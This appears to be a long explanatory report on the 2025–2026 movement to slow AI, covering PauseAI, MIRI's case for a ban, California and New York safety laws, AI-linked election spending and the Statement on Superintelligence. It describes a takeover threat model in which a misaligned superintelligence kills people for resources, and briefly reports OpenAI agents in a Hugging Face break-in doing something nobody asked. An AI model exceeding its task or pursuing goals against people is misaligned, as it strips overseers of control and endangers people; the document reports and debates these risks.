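The participants also had very different estimates of the danger. Abramovitch thought PauseAI's position made sense only to someone who put the chance of extinction extremely high. Colbourn answered that no other industry could get away with even a 1% chance of killing everybody. Matthew Barnett would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but said he might campaign loudly for one that cut it by ten points. A strict longtermist would accept the smaller cut too, since under Bostrom's rule a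 cut of just 0.0000005 points would justify a five-year delay. Values therefore matter when the effect is very small, but at ten points the two agree. The dispute is then over whether a pause could achieve a cut anywhere near that large, which Barnett thinks is implausible.

### The split within PauseAI

Elmore's attacks on individuals divided the campaigners. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, complained that she had repeatedly likened him to a supporter of slavery after he went to a conference that Anthropic staff also attended. He added that Yudkowsky had objected to her attacks on Anthropic's Amanda Askell. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, defended her approach. He argued that people who join AI companies mostly hear congratulations, and that somebody should tell them the work is wrong.

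*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that hostility of this kind could contribute to conflict and catastrophe. But a commenter in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a discussion of the international organisation's formal break with Elmore's group, argues that if AI companies really are gambling with everyone's lives, it would be strange to have no moral opinion of the people who run them. The split was public by September 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander sided with the international organisation but still told American readers that they could join PauseAI US and put up with its flaws.

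Elmore is strict about obeying the law, and she expelled the future founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

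### MIRI's case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out the institute's position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers.

They then argue that training a system to behave well does not give it the goals its makers had in mind. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy, but people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none. Similarly, an AI could end up wanting something that only loosely resembles what its makers rewarded. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the energy and materials that keep people alive, and it would win any fight over those resources,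 so it could kill people without hating them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning from accidents, as engineers normally do, will not work for AI, because the first failure of a system powerful enough to kill everyone leaves nobody to correct it. Methods that worked on weaker systems may also fail on one this powerful.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that restraint by one company or country would not be enough, because a careless developer anywhere could cause the disaster. They want a treaty under which inspectors monitor advanced chips. The limit for anyone outside this system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research into more efficient methods, since these reduce the number of chips a developer needs. As a last resort, the treaty's members would destroy a data centre in a country that refused to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out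 superintelligence for ever, and they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might one day build it safely.

### How effective altruists received the book

William MacAskill agreed that a takeover by misaligned AI is an enormously important risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointed him. He found its comparison with evolution weak, and thought they had confused imperfect alignment with catastrophic misalignment and assumed that AI's abilities would jump suddenly. Clara Collier similarly argued in Asterisk that if progress is gradual, developers get many chances to learn from systems too weak to kill everyone. She thought the claim that there will be only one chance therefore needed a defence, and could not find one in the book.

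In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked them to do, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. As their critics would expect, people survived and were able to investigate the break-in, but it remains unclear whether the lessons will apply to a far more capable system.

MacAskill thought a ban extremely unlikely and feared that a badly run one would mean more competitors when the race resumed. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky and Soares left others to work out the details of an unprecedented treaty, at a time when Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening an American ally. He would have preferred something closer to existing nuclear agreements.

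MacAskill, who did as much as anyone to define longtermism, rejects the ban. Many PauseAI volunteers want a halt but don't care much about the far future. Two longtermists who value future generations equally can still want opposite policies if one puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the other at 95%.

Some politicians took the book more seriously than its reviewers did. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that it persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the danger. When Soares went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to meet one member of Congress, about six came to question him. MIRI has promised to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up.

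### Max Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely, while Camp B does not want anyone to race. He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, whereas Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a 2023 statement about extinction alongside their critics, but when Tegmark offered the heads of the American companies the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, none signed.

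Several readers accepted the distinction but disliked being asked to pick a side. They feared that people who might otherwise have changed their minds would start defending a camp. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls the framing "counterproductive". Others pointed out that Camp B combines people who never want superintelligence with people who want it once it is safe, though the two groups would ask for the same thing today. An OpenAI employee refused to sign the statement for reasons that fit neither camp well. He thought nobody could define superintelligence precisely enough to prohibit it, and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy.

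Amodei fits Camp A, but he has called for laws that let the government block unsafe models, so the link between camp and policy is looser than Tegmark suggested. The division also leaves out people who support both alignment research and a slowdown. One reader proposed a third camp for them, and another replied that hardly anyone who claims to support both really works for both.

A former effective altruist concluded that most of the movement was in Camp A. Denkenberger answered with his 2025 poll, in which most voters favoured some kind of halt. The former effective altruist replied that the voters included no large donors and no one from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours. Both could be right if the people who control funding are less keen on a pause than forum readers are.

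### Funders during 2026

Opinion among effective altruists changed faster than grants did. Pause campaigners had long criticised 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, for advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026, the charity's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* urged readers to speak up about AI and argued that the public could probably influence events more than the companies. It also described how America and China might agree to slow down.

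Coefficient Giving's new call for founders, Project Tailwind, covers technical safety work and the organisations that support it. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, more than four times PauseAI US's yearly budget, and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Da Rui and Fournes warned in the middle of the year that PauseAI would run out of money in October, but it was still organising rallies in late November.

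Gates (2026), who once founded a campaign group, wrote on 25 November in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thought that new money would be useful within weeks, and that groups used to scarcity often fail to act on chances to achieve something ambitious.

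## From California's SB 1047 to the 2026 midterm elections

While PauseAI campaigned for a halt, better-funded AI safety groups asked lawmakers for rules that would let development continue. Their first big attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Supporters and opponents of such rules then fought over other bills and, in 2026, over the elections for Congress, where each side spent more than $30 million.

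### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied only to very large models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered modified versions of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the cost thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. A start-up that spent $20 million training its own model would therefore have stayed exempt.

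Wiener was concerned with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale by an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

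Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or help cause critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the state could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation.

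### The sponsors and their money

In California, a bill's sponsors are often outside groups that help write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047.

Of SB 1047's three sponsors, only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund has an obvious tie to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving gave the fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, roughly $10 million in 2022 and 2023. Encode Justice began in 2020 as a teenager's campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with algorithms that score defendants. Economic Security California Action comes from a network that Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, helped start to promote guaranteed incomes. The group's statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), presented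 the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account.

### Who opposed the bill, and why

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Most of Silicon Valley opposed it, including Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, as did some leading Democrats, such as Nancy Pelosi. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

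The opponents' best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk, and it counted removing safeguards as a modification. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, but the duty of care extended to modified copies that the developer could not recall. Meta, which released its models openly, might have kept its most capable ones private under the bill.

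AI companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including weakening the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted some of them, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it.

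Newsom began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his main objection, that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give people a "false sense of security". SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) adds that he wanted rules to depend on how people used a system, for example whether it made critical decisions.

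Governor Newsom had a point that a smaller model might also help someone build a weapon. But that was a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it, and the cost limit he disliked protected start-ups. A year later, he signed a law that used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Would it have delayed AI?

Many opponents called SB 1047 a decelerationist bill. Its separate duties would have affected the timing of a new model as follows:

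| Duty | When it applied | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Security, a shutdown switch and a safety plan | Before training | Some preparation, mostly the first time |
| Identity checks on customers renting enough computing power for a covered model | Before the customer's training run | Little, since it is mostly paperwork |
| Tests for critical harm | Before release | As long as the tests take |
| No release or ordinary use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Until the risk is acceptable | Possibly indefinite |
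| Signed statement of compliance | Up to 30 days after first release | None |
| Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours of learning of it | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None directly |

Only the ban on unreasonable risk could have kept a model out of use for long. It would also have covered use inside the company, apart from training and testing, so a developer could not have used a dangerous unreleased model to write software. But the ban did not limit training, so a company could have kept building larger models in the meantime, which a pause would forbid.

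A developer also did not need the state's permission to release a model. It judged the risk itself and sent its statement to the attorney general after release, though the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. Wiener said the bill merely wrote into law what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A company that kept those promises would have faced little extra delay unless its model was dangerous.

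The first draft of SB 1047 was stricter. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", for which a developer had to reasonably believe that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one. By the time the bill passed, Wiener had replaced this with a duty of reasonable care.

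The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to AI hardware. That would have helped more people build AI, which suggests the bill was not meant to slow it down. Someone who wanted a pause could still support SB 1047 as a first step, but people could also support it without wanting to delay AI.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

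Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed that September. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
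|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown switch and outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
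| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York both dropped the one rule that could have blocked the release of a dangerous model. The remaining rules let the public and officials see how a company handles risk, and the company can be fined for breaking its published plan. The laws slow AI even less than SB 1047 would have, yet Bores's work on the RAISE Act made him the AI industry's first target in the 2026 elections.

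### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI (Fortune, 2025). It wants a single set of national AI rules to override state laws. Texas Public Radio names its founders as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

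Four people supplied 99% of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. The group claimed a total of over $140 million for its whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

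One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation by Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another ad funded by an AI super PAC praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could easily miss either ad's connection to AI.

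The backers' enthusiasm faded during 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff. The main committee received no new donations in the third quarter. It had also drifted from its purpose, spending $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

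### Public First and Anthropic's money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. It too has separate committees for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and Republicans (Defending Our Values). Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so Anthropic's gift was at most a quarter of the total.

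In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction has a limited effect because, if Anthropic pays for a group's lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First, like Leading the Future, therefore depends on people who profit from AI.

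Many of the smaller donors came from the rationalist and effective altruist communities. When Bores and Wiener announced in October 2025 that they were running for Congress, people wrote long posts on LessWrong asking readers to donate, and many commenters said they had given each candidate the maximum of about $7,000. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* suggests these donations may help explain why Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. Effective altruists had tried electoral politics before, in 2022, when a committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a policy researcher running for Congress in Oregon, who lost his primary heavily.

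By 20 October 2026, the groups that wanted stronger safeguards had outspent Leading the Future. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's totals from federal filings:

| | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | $26 million | $8 million | $34 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million | $39 million |

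### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner was almost certain to enter Congress. He was far from the favourite when Leading the Future attacked him in November 2025. Bores said the group's backers "sound terrified", and Weigel (2025) judged in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack helped him.

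According to CNBC's count, Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Public First's Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's total for both networks is $21.3 million, about $2 million lower than CNBC's. Jobs and Democracy's spending, by CNBC's count, was about 34 times PauseAI US's yearly budget. On 23 June, Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%.

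Bores's AI allies spent well over one and a half times as much as his AI opponents, so Politico was misleading when it wrote after the November elections that he had been "buried by Big Tech's coffers" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that Lasher had the support of Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. Israel was also a major issue in the campaign. The gap was only four points, so the attacks may have made the difference, but so may any of these other factors.

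Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat. By October, Lasher had called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days around the vote, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending.

### The November results

Both networks mostly chose safe candidates. As of the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. These records show that the networks were good at picking winners, but not that their money caused the wins.

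Leading the Future did worse when it took risks. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, lists two more defeats for Republicans the network supported, in Montana and North Carolina.

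Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But several Republicans whom Public First had backed also lost. In Florida, its Republican committee spent about $1.6 million helping Scott Singer win his primary, but he lost the general election to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported. Tomorrow Together, a newer committee that wants regulation of AI and data centres, won all six of its races, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

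Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a committee's record depended heavily on which party it had supported. Transformer's editor concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but larger shares said the same of other issues, such as the cost of living. In another, where people named their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

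Voters may want more than the safety committees have asked for. In CNBC's survey, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. The RAISE Act, which made Bores the safety groups' champion, does not require a pause.

### What the new Congress could pass

Hashim expects a law in early 2027 requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models. The approval requirement would go beyond anything in SB 1047, because a company would have to wait for an official's decision before releasing even a safe model. How much that slowed AI would depend on how long the agency took to decide.

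National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious. It considers a federal law overriding the states' rules far less likely now, which is a defeat for Leading the Future's main aim, but warns that Democrats disagree about what to pass instead. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

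## The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human Assembly: other reasons to slow AI

Many people who want AI to slow down have no connection with effective altruism and give little thought to the far future. Their reasons include lost jobs, harm to children, religious belief and distrust of billionaires. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has twice brought large numbers of them together. In October 2025 it published a statement against superintelligence that both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed. In September 2026 it held a conference in Washington where Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders.

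### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

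Scientific consensus matters most to someone who fears extinction, but someone who objects to a few companies deciding everybody's future also wants public consent, and could go on objecting after every scientist was satisfied. When Max Tegmark, the institute's president, promoted the statement in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one reader said they would happily have signed it if scientific consensus had been the only condition, as decades of living in California had made them sceptical of direct democracy.

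The institute did not define superintelligence precisely or say how anyone would measure either condition. Its website describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its announcement uses "most," a threshold developers would reach sooner. Tegmark replied that lawmakers could settle the wording later. He compared this to laws against child pornography, where people agreed they needed a ban before experts worked out the definitions.

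Zvi Mowshowitz read the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he suggested that a reasonable version might not noticeably slow AI for the next few years. He wrote this soon after the statement's launch, and it is less reassuring to the companies a year later.

### Who signed and who did not

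The early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two American evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the total has since passed 134,000.

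None of the signatories the institute promoted at the launch is known mainly as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, one of the company heads who turned down Tegmark's invitation to sign, gave the clearest refusal of anyone whom others place in the movement. William MacAskill has argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any one country or company to do it. His plan differs from a prohibition, although such a coalition could wait until both of the statement's conditions were met.

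A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a separate statement, circulated among alignment researchers mostly outside the leading companies, that some declined to sign even though they agreed with it. Tegmark says an employee of a top AI company would have signed the institute's statement but feared for his career. Tegmark offered to collect signatures that would count only once five or ten colleagues had also agreed. An OpenAI employee who opposed the statement replied that, as far as he knew, nobody there had suffered for signing a petition in favour of SB 1047.

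The institute's tone may also have put some people off. One signatory who received an email with the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" thought it would alienate undecided employees of large technology companies.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The assembly took place on 15 September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300, including clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The institute had prepared for it in March with 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI.

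Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power, but asked for different things:

| | The 2025 statement | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A ban until both conditions hold | A permanent ban | Signed the statement, but asked at the assembly for a slower pace |
| Other advanced AI | No restriction | A pause until safety rules exist | Slower development under a national regulator |
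| China | No mention | A treaty to pause together | No American chips, technology or knowledge, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |

Sanders hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty when they met at the White House the following week. Bannon's plan would make such a treaty harder to reach, because China would have less reason to admit inspectors after America expelled Chinese citizens. But if the plan's export controls held China back, America could slow down for longer without losing its lead. The researchers sent home from American laboratories would, however, take what they knew with them.

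Both men were answering Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who had objected that weekend that a moratorium would let China overtake America. Bannon asked why Americans should let the Chinese Communist Party set their pace, according to Texas Public Radio. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers."

The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*. A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whom MIRI's book had helped to persuade of the danger, introduced their bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has working rules, and up to 20 years in prison for violations. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill also favours export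 controls, so Sanders is closer to Bannon on chips than their speeches suggested.

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than the institute does. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that models already on sale qualify, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but describes the bill as unlikely to pass. The Democrats' victory in November improved its chances, though it would still need Republican votes.

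### Jobs, children, religion and power

Sanders fears that AI could escape human control, but he usually begins with who owns it. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (Sanders, 2025), he asks whether a handful of billionaires should shape the future without democratic input. He cites his own staff's estimate that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including those of 40% of registered nurses and 89% of fast-food workers. That total would be roughly six in ten American jobs. The estimate is of what machines could do, and employers might adopt them much more slowly.

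Sanders also asked, in an interview covered by Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), what would restrain politicians from starting wars once they were risking robots instead of soldiers, and what happens to teenagers whose closest friend is a chatbot.

The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further than Sanders on work. For most of the time he spent writing a book on the AI industry, he wanted governments to build a "pause button", a way to halt AI if necessary, but he came to see this as inadequate. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in Obsolete, he argues that the problem is the industry's aim of replacing people, an objection that better safety research would not remove. He also doubts that "aligning" machines that can do everyone's job means much in a world with so many despots.

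Religious signatories have a similar reason to oppose superintelligence even if it behaves well. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals who signed the 2025 statement, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Someone who believes that human beings have a special place in creation would find no consolation in happy AI successors, whereas Matthew Barnett's utilitarian argument gives their happiness full weight. Moore does want powerful AI tools for curing diseases.

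Distrust of concentrated power is the reason for slowing AI that these groups share most fully with longtermists, many of whom also worry about someone using AI to take over. This distrust also crosses party lines. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative who helped Beck write a book on the subject says Sanders's article "sounds like something I could have written". He expected to disagree with Sanders about the remedy, because he distrusts sweeping regulation almost as much as he distrusts the companies.

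### Where the remedies conflict

A slowdown can help workers without achieving what longtermists want from it. Suppose a law delays advanced AI by five years, but researchers learn nothing in that time and the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%. A truck driver gets five more years of wages. By Nick Bostrom's arithmetic, the longtermist gains nothing and loses a little, because war and pandemics still threaten humanity during the delay.

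If researchers then showed that superintelligence was safe, most longtermists would want to build it. Lovely would not, and neither would the truck driver unless he had another way to support himself. A government could satisfy many workers without slowing AI by sharing out the profits from it, but that would not reduce the risk of extinction. A good enough offer from the industry could therefore break up alliances between the two groups.

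Parents who want to protect their children from chatbots need yet another set of laws. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a pause in training new models would remove the chatbots already on sale. Age limits and legal liability would help more, but companies could accept both and still race to build more capable systems.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 to ban data centre construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A longtermist might support that as a way to limit computing power. However, companies could still train models in their existing data centres, with methods that improve every year, and might build the next ones in countries with weaker oversight. A single county's refusal may be all that people living beside the site wanted, but it matters even less to the longtermist, because the developer can go to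 the next county.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* casts doubt on whether the different campaigns can combine. It reports that many local campaigners complain about water use, and agrees with some AI safety advocates that this problem is greatly exaggerated. Effective altruists who pride themselves on following the evidence would find it awkward to campaign on a claim they think is wrong. Some of the industry's other opponents, in turn, regard talk of extinction as hype that helps AI companies sell their products, a complaint similar to that of the AI ethics critics.

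Breaking up OpenAI, which Sanders supports, would reduce one company's power, but anyone who fears a race would worry about creating several new competitors. Someone who mainly fears monopoly also has good reason to want powerful open models, which anybody can download, but a longtermist who fears engineered pandemics will want to keep the most dangerous models private, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Bannon's policy on China also implies closed models, since Chinese companies can download an open one as easily as Americans can.

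### Local votes and national polls

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres won nearly every ballot measure on the issue. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints.

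These results are good evidence that data centres are unpopular with people who might have to live near one, but weaker evidence that those people want to slow AI. The votes took place where somebody cared enough to put the question on the ballot, and a person can vote against a data centre in her town while using ChatGPT every day. Congress has also considered dealing with the costs alone. The Ratepayer Protection Act, due for a House vote in the week of the assembly, would protect households from higher electricity prices and let construction continue.

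National polls measure opinion of AI more directly. In an NBC survey that Understanding AI cites, 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. The Future of Life Institute's own poll, published with its 2025 statement, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the existing, unregulated pace. Tegmark used this last figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% must include people who had no opinion or wanted only modest rules.

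The 64% figure is a better guide, though the institute had an interest in the result and "until scientists agree it is safe" is an easy condition to accept. CNBC's survey is more useful because respondents could choose between stopping and continuing. Just over half of registered voters wanted a pause until Congress passes rules. Support of that size cannot come mainly from effective altruists, since Giving What We Can has about 11,000 pledgers worldwide.

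### Irreplaceable

The campaign group Irreplaceable tries to turn this general discontent into a movement. It launched on 28 August 2026 and promises to win "a say" in how companies use AI, "a stake" in the economy it creates and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. The first two demands resemble those of Sanders and the unions. A longtermist could make the third, although the group applies it to "the planet" as well as to people.

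On 20 October, Irreplaceable sponsored student walkouts across the country. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* says organisers expected more than 50 locations to take part. The students' reasons varied by campus. At Florida A&M, they talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. At the Colorado School of Mines, the organiser was mainly concerned about the climate but also complained of classmates who cheat with AI, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Protesters in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium on data centres. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "educators, not ed-tech", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports.

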